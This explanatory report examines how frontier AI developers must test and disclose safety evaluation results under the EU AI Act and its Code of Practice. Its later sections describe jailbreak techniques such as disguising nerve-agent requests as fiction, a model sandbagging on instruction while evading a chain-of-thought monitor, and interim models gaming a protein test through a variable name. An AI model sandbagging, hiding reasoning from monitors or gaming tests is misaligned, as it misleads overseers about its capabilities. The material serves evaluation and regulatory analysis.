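# Publishing AI safety evaluation results under the EU AI Act: what frontier developers disclose, to whom and when

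## What safety evaluations are and how their results came to be published

General-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into many different products. Before releasing such a model, a developer usually tests whether it could help someone build a biological weapon or break into a computer network, and whether its safeguards work. For years developers published some of the results by choice. The EU's AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) now requires developers of the most capable models to run and document such tests, and the European Commission can demand the documents.

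Under the Act, a model's provider is the company that develops it, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. The strictest rules for models concern systemic risk, a large-scale risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models. The Act presumes that a model poses this risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, counted GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet among the models above that threshold. Article 2, as it stands in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based.

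### Testing capabilities and testing safeguards

A model evaluation is any structured test of what a model can do, tends to do or can be made to do. Some evaluations are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with an agreed scoring method. Others are uplift studies, in which researchers compare how well one group of people does a task with the model's help and how well another group does it without.

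To test a model's cybersecurity capability, a tester might install a program with a known security flaw on an isolated machine, give the model a command line and ask it to fetch a file that only an intruder could reach. The tester would repeat this several times with each of fifty programs and report the success rate. A high rate is good evidence that the model has the skill, but a low rate is harder to interpret, because the model may have had too little time, no debugging tools or a clumsy prompt, or may have refused the task. Elicitation means getting a model to show its full ability in a test, through tools, prompts, computing power or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow set of examples). A low success rate therefore offers little reassurance unless the tester also describes the elicitation used.

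A safeguard is a measure that keeps a capability from doing harm. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, run separate programs that screen questions and answers, and close the accounts of people who misuse the product. To test these safeguards, a team might write several hundred requests for help making a nerve agent, disguising them as fiction, translating them or splitting them into innocent-looking steps, and count how often the system returns usable instructions. This is adversarial testing, a deliberate attempt to make a model fail or cause harm, which most of the industry calls red teaming.

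Judging a model's risk requires both kinds of result. A model that does very well on the hacking test may still be fit for release if its safeguards hold. But even a high refusal rate may not keep a model from being dangerous once someone steals its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and trains it to stop refusing.

### From model cards to the Seoul commitments

The practice of publishing a document alongside a model began with concern about systems that worked well for some people and badly for others, such as face analysis software. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), by Margaret Mitchell, Timnit Gebru and colleagues, most of them at Google, proposed that developers attach a short record to each model listing its intended uses and its error rates for different groups of people. Model cards came with no guarantee of outside testing and did not yet cover dangerous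 capabilities.

OpenAI's system card for GPT-4, published in March 2023, made dangerous capabilities central to published safety testing. A system card is a document that a developer publishes with a model to describe its testing and safeguards, and this one ran to about sixty pages. OpenAI had more than fifty outside experts probe the model, and it printed examples of harmful answers from an early version beside the released version's answers. It also let the Alignment Research Center, a Californian non-profit, test whether the model could copy itself and acquire resources on its own. GPT-4 was ineffective at this in the tests. However, OpenAI disclosed that the testers could not fine-tune the model and never had the final version, so the best-known outside test of the time may not have elicited everything the model could do. In the accompanying technical report, OpenAI withheld the model's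 size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety.

Four months later, seven companies promised the US government that they would publish evaluation results. EPIC's *White House Announces New, Voluntary Commitments from Leading AI Companies* (2023) lists them as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Under the terms in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), they would publish a report for every significant new model within scope, including the safety evaluations they had conducted and the results of adversarial testing. They promised to report on dangerous capabilities only "to the extent that these are responsible to publicly disclose", and each company would judge that for itself. The companies also committed to internal and external red teaming before major releases and to drawing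 on independent experts, but not to letting those experts publish. The Associated Press, in a story that PBS carried as *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023), noted that the commitments left open who would audit the technology or hold the companies to account.

The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful overall than any then released, so a company could release a model slightly weaker than GPT-4 without having to produce a report. In September, when eight more companies joined, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model. This extended the commitments to developers behind the frontier but still excluded a company's smaller models.

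At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let governments test their models before release, but the arrangement gave the UK's AI Safety Institute no power to require access. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given the institute the access they had agreed to, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024).

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced a broader set of promises from AI companies. A UK government press release counted sixteen companies, including firms from China and the United Arab Emirates. The central promise was that each company would publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. This would be a standing document rather than a report on each model, and it would set out the thresholds at which the company would consider a risk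 intolerable and the steps it would take if they were reached. A few developers had begun to publish such documents in September 2023. The European rules later adopted the idea and the name, and a provider's Framework now sets out how it assesses and limits systemic risk.

The *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), as reproduced in AGORA, gave companies considerable discretion over outside testing and publication. Companies affirm external red teaming as current best practice, but they have to consider the results of independent evaluators and governments only "as appropriate". They must also explain "how, if at all" outsiders take part in assessing risk, so a company can comply by saying that none do. They can withhold information from the public if releasing it would increase risk or would divulge sensitive commercial information to a degree disproportionate to the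 benefit. They should still share the withheld detail with trusted actors, such as their home governments, a provision that went further than the White House text. The EU has since built on much the same division, with a fuller account for the authorities and a shorter one for the public.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twenty companies that have joined the Seoul commitments, four of them after the summit, and twelve companies with a published policy. The policies vary widely in their commitments on evaluation results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, published in December 2025, rated twelve providers and gave them scores between 0% and 77% for transparency of evaluation results. Anthropic scored highest, for commitments to share summaries with the public and fuller information with others, while Google DeepMind scored 43% and had made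 no commitment to publish results. All twelve scored zero on letting external evaluators write their reports independently and without suppression. The scores rate written commitments, so a company's practice may be better or worse than its score.

### Why developers publish, and why they hold back

The most obvious reason to publish is that customers want evidence. A bank that builds a product on another company's model will have to answer for what the product does, so it wants that evidence before it signs a contract. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) rated thirteen companies' openness about their models on a 100-point scale. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which fits this explanation, although Amazon also sells mainly to businesses and scored in the middle group.

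Reputation seems to have a weaker effect. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the five members of the Frontier Model Forum (an industry association) that the index covers, all ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large developers want to avoid a bad ranking but gain little from a very good one. Governments also put pressure on the companies, since the companies made their promises to them. Investors and insurers add pressure too, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that they need some way to verify that the safeguards a company describes exist.

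In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of leading AI companies, most of them from OpenAI, complained in an open letter that their companies held a great deal of information about risks but had only weak obligations to share it. Some developers now promise to give their employees summaries of test results.

Developers also have reasons not to publish, some good and some self-serving. If a safeguard report reproduces the prompts that bypassed the safeguards, attackers can reuse them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) lists such security concerns alongside trade secrets, privacy, compelled speech and the delay that reporting can cause. Delay matters a lot when companies are racing each other, because the people who would write up the tests are often still running them.

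Developers also worry about liability. A published finding that a model gave dangerous help may be used in court as proof that its developer knew of the danger. The sums in AI litigation can be large. Wan and colleagues cite Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, though that case was about copyright in training data.

Outsiders cannot tell from a published document whether a developer omitted something for a good reason or because it was convenient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* states that companies must sometimes protect trade secrets, but that low transparency makes models harder for researchers and policymakers to study. Brundage and colleagues argue that public documents rarely contain enough information to establish the exact conditions of a test or whether the developer softened or withheld a bad result. They add that developers can heavily influence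 the timing, scope and publication of outside assessments that rely on confidential information. Because many of the details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret, they do not think publishing more would be enough, and they recommend independent auditors with deep access to confidential information, as in financial auditing.

Voluntary openness has not grown steadily. The average score in the transparency index rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to 40 in 2025. Part of that fall may be due to changes in the index, because the 2025 edition used new indicators and included companies that earlier editions had not scored. But some companies did stop disclosing certain information. AI21 Labs, for example, disclosed its training compute and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025, even though its overall score was still far higher than its first.

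### Developers, testers and regulators

The developers that come up most often are OpenAI, which makes the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google, whose DeepMind laboratory makes Gemini; Meta; Elon Musk's xAI, which makes Grok; and the French company Mistral. The best-known Chinese developers are DeepSeek and Alibaba.

METR is a non-profit that measures how well models carry out long tasks on their own. It grew out of the team at the Alignment Research Center that tested GPT-4. Apollo Research, in London, specialises in tests for deception, such as whether a model will hide its aims from the people overseeing it. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body formerly called the AI Safety Institute, tests models for national security risks and checks how strong their safeguards are. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Department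 of Commerce, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers.

Unlike all of these, the AI Office has legal powers. It is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models, and it is small for the job. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the Office's new powers began, according to Stan (2026) in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*.

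### The dates in the AI Act

The Act came into force in stages. Most deadlines for a model depend on the date it was placed on the market, meaning first made available in the EU.

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2024 | The AI Act enters into force |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission releases the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which providers may sign to show compliance |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties of general-purpose model providers begin to apply |
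| 2 August 2026 | The Commission gains its powers to enforce those duties, including by fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Providers must have brought models placed on the market before 2 August 2025 into compliance |

For the first year, providers had duties but faced no fines from the Commission for neglecting them. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information soon after that year ended, on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

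The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law of July 2026, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applications, to December 2027 and August 2028. It did not change the dates for general-purpose models. There has been some confusion about this, and Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that people widely describe the law as a postponement. In the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amendments to Article 111 leave paragraph 3 unchanged, which contains the 2027 deadline for older models. The amendments to Article 113 also leave point (b) unchanged, which started the providers' duties in August 2025. The amended articles in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions* show the same dates.

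A company can therefore have models on two different timetables. A model it placed on the market in June 2025 has until August 2027 to comply, while a model it released in September 2025 had to comply from the day of its release.

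## Finding out which EU duties apply and who must receive the results

A company needs to know which duties it has before it can work out its deadlines. The Act's rules on adversarial testing apply if its model is general-purpose, carries systemic risk and is on the EU market. Whether the company has signed the Code affects how it proves compliance and what it has promised to send or publish.

### Is the model general-purpose?

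Article 3(63) of the Act defines a general-purpose AI model by its "significant generality" but gives no numerical threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) supply one. Under the Commission's indicative test, a model is general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 computing operations and it can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much computing to train a model with one billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) on a large amount of data.

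A model can exceed the compute threshold without being a general-purpose AI model. One of the Commission's examples is a model trained with 10^24 operations that can only transcribe speech. A model below the threshold can still qualify if its abilities are unusually broad. The model behind a chatbot like Claude clearly qualifies, and the doubtful cases are mostly models for music, speech or images.

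The guidelines do not bind providers, because only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively. But the Commission will base its enforcement on them, so a provider that reads the Act differently will probably have to defend its reading.

### Does the model carry systemic risk?

Under the current text of the AI Act's *Article 51*, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a hundred times the mark for general-purpose models. The European Commission can also designate a model below that threshold if it finds the model's capabilities or impact equivalent. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts.

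Under Article 52, a provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the training-compute threshold or learning that it will. Developers budget their computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run begins. The notification may therefore be due before there is a model to evaluate. It should give the estimate to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10^25 floating-point operations, and explain how the provider arrived at it.

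A provider can argue in its notification that its model is an exception. The burden of proof is on the provider, which should submit actual or forecast benchmark results to show that the model does not match the most advanced models. The Commission also strongly advises it to include details such as the model's architecture and number of parameters. The provider's duties continue while the Commission considers the argument. If the Commission accepts it, the extra duties end when the provider hears of the decision, but the provider must notify again if the facts change substantially.

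In the Commission's view, a model with dangerous capabilities carries systemic risk however well the provider has safeguarded it, and the safeguards count only towards the provider's duty to mitigate that risk.

A provider that contests the classification has an unusual incentive to show that its model is weak. Poor elicitation would lower the model's scores and strengthen the provider's case, so the Commission should ask how hard the provider tried to elicit the model's full ability. Providers will probably contest the classification more often over time. The compute threshold stays at 10^25 FLOP until the Commission changes it, but the Commission does not treat "most advanced" as a fixed level. As developers use more compute, more models will cross the threshold while remaining well behind the most advanced ones.

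### Is the model on the EU market?

Under Article 3, a provider makes a model available in the EU by supplying it there for distribution or use in the course of a commercial activity, whether or not anyone pays. The provider can supply it through an API (a connection that lets other companies' software use the model), a download, a cloud service or an app. A provider based outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before making the model available.

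A developer that keeps a model in-house may still have duties. According to IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act*, the Act regulates only models on the EU market and excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they are placed on it. But developers can also use models internally for other purposes. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) says that a provider also places a model on the market when it builds the model into its own AI system and makes that system available or puts it into service. Models used in purely internal processes are exempt if those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

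The Commission bases this on Recital 97. Recitals help courts interpret a law but do not create duties by themselves, so it is uncertain how far the Commission could enforce this against a developer that used a frontier model only internally.

The European Commission's guidelines also take a broad view of what counts as one model. A model's life begins with the large pre-training run, the main round of training that gives the model its general abilities. Anything the provider develops from that run, before or after release, is still the same model. A new name or version number therefore does not necessarily mean a new model, and the provider has to keep its documentation up to date and keep assessing risk for as long as the model is in use.

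A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the original model's training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Most businesses that fine-tune someone else's model therefore don't have a provider's duties.

### What the Act requires for test results

Article 53(1)(a) requires providers of general-purpose models to draw up technical documentation and keep it up to date. The documentation must include the model's "training and testing process and the results of its evaluation" (European Commission, *Article 53*). The provider gives it to the AI Office or a national authority on request. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model poses systemic risk.

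Annex XI lists the minimum contents of this documentation. For a model with systemic risk, the provider must describe its evaluation strategies and results in detail, including its criteria, its metrics and its method for identifying the model's limitations. Where applicable, it must also describe the measures it took to carry out internal or external adversarial testing, and any adaptations such as fine-tuning.

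Article 53(1)(b) requires providers to give separate documentation, without being asked, to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The documentation must give these companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model, subject to the protection of trade secrets. The minimum contents, listed in Annex XII, include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, technical requirements and information about its training data, but not its evaluation results. A provider could hardly explain a model's limitations without drawing on its test results, but these companies have no express right to see the scores.

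Article 55(1) adds duties for providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate their models with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing" (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents and protect their models from cyberattack. The version in Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models*, which incorporates the Digital Omnibus, has the same wording.

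The article does not specify who should do adversarial testing. The European Commission's *Recital 114* calls for evaluation, particularly before a model's first release, with internal or independent external testing "as appropriate". The Act therefore has no general requirement for external testing, although the Code goes further.

Under Articles 53 and 55, authorities must handle the information they obtain in accordance with Article 78, which requires them to keep it confidential and protect trade secrets. Article 78 does not prevent a provider from publishing its own results.

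| Recipient | What the Act requires | What the Code adds for signatories |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Technical documentation on request, including evaluation results and, for models with systemic risk, adversarial testing; notification of systemic risk and reports of serious incidents without a request | The Framework and a Model Report on each model with systemic risk, without waiting for a request |
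| Companies building on the model | Documentation of the model's capabilities and limitations, with no express duty to include evaluation results | A standard form on which to document the model |
| The public | A summary of the content used for training, but no evaluation results | A summary of the Framework and Model Report, where necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk |

The Act requires providers to carry out adversarial testing and document it, but not to publish the results. The wording of Article 53(1) supports this reading. Point (d) requires providers to make a summary of the training content "publicly available", a phrase the legislators did not use for evaluation results. The documentation in point (a) is for authorities, and the documentation in point (b) is for other companies. The European Commission also lists the training summary as the only document that providers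 have to publish.

Article 55 arguably sometimes requires publication indirectly. A provider must mitigate systemic risks, and others may be able to protect themselves only if they know about a danger. If a model became very good at finding flaws in hospital software, for example, the people who maintain that software might need a warning. The Code similarly calls for public summaries where they are necessary to assess or mitigate systemic risk, and it cites Article 55(1) among its legal bases. Even on this reading, the provider would have to publish only what helped to reduce the risk, which could be much less than its full results.

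### Who has signed the Code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* has separate chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter, which Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote, is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk. It turns the short phrases of Article 55 into detailed measures. For example, under the Act alone, the AI Office has to ask for evaluation results, but signatories of the Code promise to send them in their Model Reports.

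On 9 September 2026, the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* listed 21 signatories of the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller companies such as Aleph Alpha and Cohere. xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list.

TechInformed had earlier counted more than 25 signatories, none of them Chinese. The Commission warns that new signatures may take time to appear on its list, but that delay would not explain a lower number. The current list is a more reliable source than early news reports for checking whether a particular company has signed.

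Meta refused to sign because it considered the Code too restrictive and thought it set Europe "down the wrong path". xAI signed only the safety chapter, which has the most detailed rules on safety tests, and objected to the rest as overreach. It therefore has to show in its own way that it meets the duties on transparency and copyright, including the documentation for companies that build on its models. For the technical documentation, it can rely partly on the safety chapter, which asks signatories to keep detailed descriptions of their evaluations, with the results, for the AI Office.

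Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025) reported that companies that decline to sign the Code lose the legal certainty that signatories enjoy. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that signatories could also expect less scrutiny and smaller fines. But a signature does not prove compliance with the Act, and the drafters write that even adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of it. A harmonised standard, a technical standard that European standards bodies draw up at the Commission's request, would give more protection, because a provider that followed it would be presumed to have met the duties it covered.

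A company that has not signed the Code has the same duties under the Act. Without a harmonised standard, Articles 53(4) and 55(2) require it to demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" and explain to the Commission why they are adequate. Meta, for example, could keep its own testing procedures and report format if it could show that they met the requirements of Article 55. The obvious way is to compare its procedures with each of the Code's measures and justify every difference. Refusing to sign may therefore create as much paperwork as signing, and the company cannot know in advance whether the Commission will accept its means of compliance.

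### What "voluntary" means

When people call the publication of safety results voluntary, they can mean three things. They may mean that a company can decline to sign the Code, as Meta did. They may mean that the Code lets a signatory judge whether a public summary is necessary. This freedom is weaker, because the signatory has promised to publish a summary if one is necessary, and the AI Office may disagree with its judgement. Or they may mean that a company can publish more than the Code requires, such as a system card with full test scores and examples of the model's answers.

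Whether a company has made commitments under the Code matters when it publishes little or nothing. If Meta published no evaluation results for a new model, it would probably not breach the Act, and it has made no commitments under the Code. If OpenAI wrongly decided that a summary was unnecessary, it would break a commitment under the Code and weaken its claim that it complies with the Act by following the Code. If OpenAI published an adequate summary but dropped the rest of its system card, it would breach neither the Act nor the Code, even though outsiders might lose more information than they would from a missing summary.

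A developer may use one section of a system card as the public summary that the Code requires and add the rest by choice. Unless the developer labels the required section, readers cannot tell which parts it could drop from the next system card without breaking a commitment.

### A hard case: Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1

Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 are one Anthropic model with different safeguards. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 at first only to vetted organisations in the United States. If the model's training took more than 10^25 operations and Fable 5.1 is available in the EU, it is unclear what duties Anthropic has to the AI Office regarding Mythos 5.1 while no customer in the EU can use it.

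The Commission's guidelines suggest that Anthropic cannot treat Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as separate models. If both came from the same pre-training run, they are the same model, and Anthropic placed that model on the market when it first made any version available in the EU. The Code leads to the same result, because Samwald and colleagues define "model" so that versions with different safety mitigations can belong to one model. For risk assessment, the term generally covers all the versions that together create the systemic risk, including the most advanced, the widely used and those with few or no safeguards. Mythos 5.1 presumably has fewer safeguards, since Anthropic limited it to vetted organisations, so assessing Fable 5.1 alone would leave out a version that the definition expressly includes.

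Anthropic has signed the Code, so it also has to decide what to put in the Model Report. Measure 7.1 calls for a description of the versions on the market "and/or used", including how their safeguards and risks differ. The Code defines use as use by the signatory or anyone else, with no geographical limit. On the Code's plain wording, the Model Report should therefore cover Mythos 5.1 even if only American organisations use it.

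Restricting Mythos 5.1 to vetted customers does not change this. The Code lists limiting API access to vetted users as an example of a safety mitigation. Anthropic could therefore cite the restriction when arguing that the model's risk is acceptable, but it would have to describe the restriction and explain why it is enough.

Anthropic would have a serious counter-argument, because the Act covers models on the EU market and Anthropic has not supplied Mythos 5.1 there. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and the Code's definition refers to the relevant versions "as the context requires", which leaves some room to exclude one. The argument is stronger for the duty in Article 53(1)(b), which documentation of Fable 5.1 would probably satisfy, since European companies can build only on that version. It is weaker for the assessment of systemic risk, because someone who stole or misused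 Mythos 5.1 in the United States could still attack a European power grid.

Some comparisons under the Code are between single versions rather than whole models. A signatory can avoid certain duties, including some external testing, if it shows that a model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one whose risks it has already found acceptable. Anthropic could not easily use Fable 5.1 to claim this exemption for Mythos 5.1 because, although the two may have the same underlying capabilities, the exemption is unavailable if a difference in safeguards could materially increase the risk. Anthropic would have a better chance of using Mythos 5.1 to claim the exemption for Fable 5.1, but it would still have to consider whether Fable 5.1's wider distribution created new risks.

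If Anthropic had instead released only Mythos 5.1, and only in the United States, it would have a good argument that it had not placed the model on the EU market. But the definition of placing on the market does not settle whether Anthropic would have supplied the model in the EU if an American customer let its staff in Dublin use it, or used it to run a service for people in France. The European Commission counts use in internal processes as placing on the market if those processes are essential to a service for third parties or affect the rights of people in the EU, which suggests that it would take a broad view.

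It is also unclear what duties Anthropic would have if it later opened Mythos 5.1 to European customers. If the two versions are one model, this would not be a new placing on the market, because the model was already there as Fable 5.1. But the Code requires a signatory to complete a new assessment and update its Model Report before deliberately changing a model that is available on the market. Anthropic could argue that admitting new customers does not change the model, but the Code also lists a material change in a model's use as a possible reason for an update. If Anthropic had justified the risk in its existing Model Report on the ground that only vetted American organisations had access, it would need to revise that justification.

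A new version number also doesn't necessarily mean a new model. If version 5.1 came from the same pre-training run as an earlier release, the Commission would regard it as a later stage of that model, and Anthropic would have to update an existing Model Report rather than write a new one.

These questions could come before the Court of Justice, but signatories can raise them sooner in the Code taskforce, which the AI Office chairs. In the meantime, Anthropic's safest course would be to cover both versions in the same Model Report, giving separate test results for each set of safeguards and stating clearly who can use each version and where.

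## Testing the model and reporting the results to the AI Office

Before placing a model with systemic risk on the EU market, a provider that has signed the Code must complete a full risk assessment. The provider identifies the risks, tests the model and decides whether the risks are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards and assesses the model again. The provider then describes the process to the AI Office in the Model Report.

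Signatories also run quicker checks during development, such as automated tests at set points in training. These checks do not have to meet the standards for the full assessment.

### The four risks that every signatory must assess

Samwald and colleagues specify four systemic risks that a signatory has to assess for every model the chapter covers:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, such as a model making it much easier for someone to develop or use a weapon
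- loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model
- cyber offence, such as a model finding and exploiting software flaws in a large attack on critical infrastructure
- harmful manipulation, meaning the use of persuasion, deception or personal targeting to distort what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do

The signatory must also look for other systemic risks, for example to public health or fundamental rights, and assess any that it finds. For each of the four specified risks, it must define measurable tiers of model capability, including at least one that the model has not reached.

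Developers' own categories do not always match this list. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra at the company's Critical level for cybersecurity, at the lower High level for biology and chemistry, and below High for AI self-improvement, which the Code treats as a possible source of loss of control. None of these ratings covers harmful manipulation, so OpenAI would need a separate analysis of that risk for its Model Report. If Critical is the top cybersecurity tier in the Framework OpenAI gives the AI Office, OpenAI now has to define a higher one.

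### What the Code demands of a test

Appendix 3.1 of the Code requires model evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. A test has internal validity if its result is as accurate as possible for the test setting and free of errors in method. A signatory can show this by using a large enough sample, keeping test questions out of the training data, repeating the test under different conditions and reading the model's transcripts.

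Two of OpenAI's tests of Astra show what can go wrong. One, ExploitBench, measures whether a model can turn 41 known flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, into working attacks. Astra scored 100%, but OpenAI thinks the model's training data may have inflated the score. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, recalled a different published flaw and used that to break in. OpenAI therefore built a second version of the test from flaws disclosed after Astra's training data ended. In the other test, the model had to pick out which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. OpenAI found from the transcripts that some interim versions of the model had worked out the number from a variable whose name included "single_true".

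External validity means the result is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. OpenAI used to test whether models could design DNA sequences that bind strongly to certain proteins, but it scored the designs using another AI model's predictions instead of laboratory results. A high score could have meant only that the tested model had learned to imitate the other model's mistakes, and OpenAI is retiring the test. Under the Code, a signatory can support a claim of external validity by documenting how its test differs from the real world.

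A test is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions. The signatory can show this without publishing the test, either by having an independent party repeat it or by giving the AI Office the data and code through a secure channel. This matters when the test questions would be dangerous to publish.

Measure 3.2 also requires some open-ended testing, in which testers explore the model without a fixed set of tasks. A benchmark can only measure the abilities its designers thought of, and open-ended testing may reveal others.

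Appendix 3.4 covers the people and resources needed for testing. The testing team must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk, which can be indicated by a relevant doctorate or three years' work in the field, among other things. It needs enough computing power for long and repeated runs, and enough engineering support to find software bugs and refusals that lower the scores. It also needs time to design, debug, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods. This is not a fixed minimum, but a signatory that allowed five days for a new kind of test would need to justify that choice.

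### Bringing out the model's full ability

Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use state-of-the-art elicitation. At a minimum, they must match the elicitation skill of the attackers in the risk scenario. A tester may need little more than good prompts to match a novice with a chatbot, but to match a professional hacking group, the tester should probably write custom software around the model, give it plenty of computing power and perhaps fine-tune it. The other minimum requirement is to match the way customers will use the model, with equivalent tools.

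The Code does not quantify attackers' skill for model testing, but it does in its rules on protecting models from theft. Those rules describe one class of attacker as roughly equal to ten experienced cybersecurity professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A signatory could use the same description for its cyber tests, and the AI Office could then judge whether the testers had comparable resources.

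Because refusals can hide what a model can do, the Code calls for testers to have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers often train a "helpful-only" version that seldom refuses. This version does not always score higher, possibly because the extra training damages some abilities. In a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35. OpenAI reported the higher score, which is the safer choice when trying to rule out a danger.

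Signatories must also minimise the risk that a model deceives its testers, for instance by sandbagging (deliberately doing badly on a test). When OpenAI instructed Astra to sandbag on a multiple-choice test of dangerous knowledge, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. OpenAI used a monitoring program to look for signs of sandbagging in the model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces before an answer. When OpenAI also told the models to avoid detection, the monitor flagged fewer than 11% of the questions Astra got wrong on purpose, compared with nearly 100% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

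OpenAI concluded that it probably could not catch covert sandbagging reliably. The experiment showed what Astra can do when told to, and is not evidence that Astra held back in its real tests. But it weakens a common reassurance, that testers saw no sign of sandbagging in the model's reasoning. A signatory that relied on that reassurance in a Model Report would need to add other evidence, such as results after fine-tuning the model to do the task well.

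### Attacking the safeguards

Appendix 3.3 requires signatories to test how well their safeguards work, including under attack. Attackers may use jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals, or fine-tune the model to remove its safeguards. The more the release decision depends on a safeguard, the broader and deeper the testing must be.

The Code sets no minimum number of attacks, and a test in which no attack succeeds can be less reassuring than it sounds. Suppose a team makes 300 independent attempts to get instructions for a nerve agent, and none succeeds. If each attempt had a 1% chance of defeating the safeguard, the probability of this result would still be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%.

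In statistical terms, the 95% upper confidence limit for the success rate is about 1%. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero, but the test cannot establish that. For a test with no successes, dividing three by the number of attempts gives a good approximation of the limit.

| Independent attempts, none successful | Highest success rate still plausible at 95% confidence | Successes that rate would produce in 10,000 attempts |
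|---|---|---|
| 300 | About 1% | About 100 |
| 3,000 | About 0.1% | About 10 |
| 30,000 | About 0.01% | About 1 |

Attackers may easily make 10,000 attempts against a product with millions of users. At a success rate of 1%, they would get about 100 sets of instructions. A safeguard with a true success rate of one in 10,000 would pass the 300-attempt test 97% of the time, but 10,000 attempts would still have a 63% chance of at least one success. One success hardly matters for harms such as insults, but one set of instructions for making a nerve agent could be enough for an attack.

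A reader can't do this calculation from the refusal rate alone. The report must also give the number of attempts, because no successful attacks in 30 attempts is much weaker evidence than none in 30,000. The reader also needs to know how independent the attempts were. If the team wrote ten prompts and reworded each thirty times, it made 300 attempts, but the rewordings of a prompt may all succeed or fail together. In the worst case, the team has only ten independent results, and the upper limit rises from 1% to about 26%.

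The attackers' skill matters too, because the limit applies only to attacks like the ones in the test. Three hundred attempts by people with an afternoon's training are weak evidence of how a specialist would do after a month on the problem. Real attackers also learn from their failures, and once one of them finds a prompt that works, others can copy it. The success rate may then jump from almost zero to almost 100% for attacks using that prompt, until the developer blocks it.

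A developer can also make a test result look better than it should by fixing the failures it finds and rerunning the same attacks. If one of the 300 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the success rate is about 1.6%. If the team then blocks that prompt and reports that none of the 300 attacks works, it has not shown that the limit has fallen to 1%, because it chose the fix with those attacks in mind. It would need to test the fix on a new set of attacks to show that.

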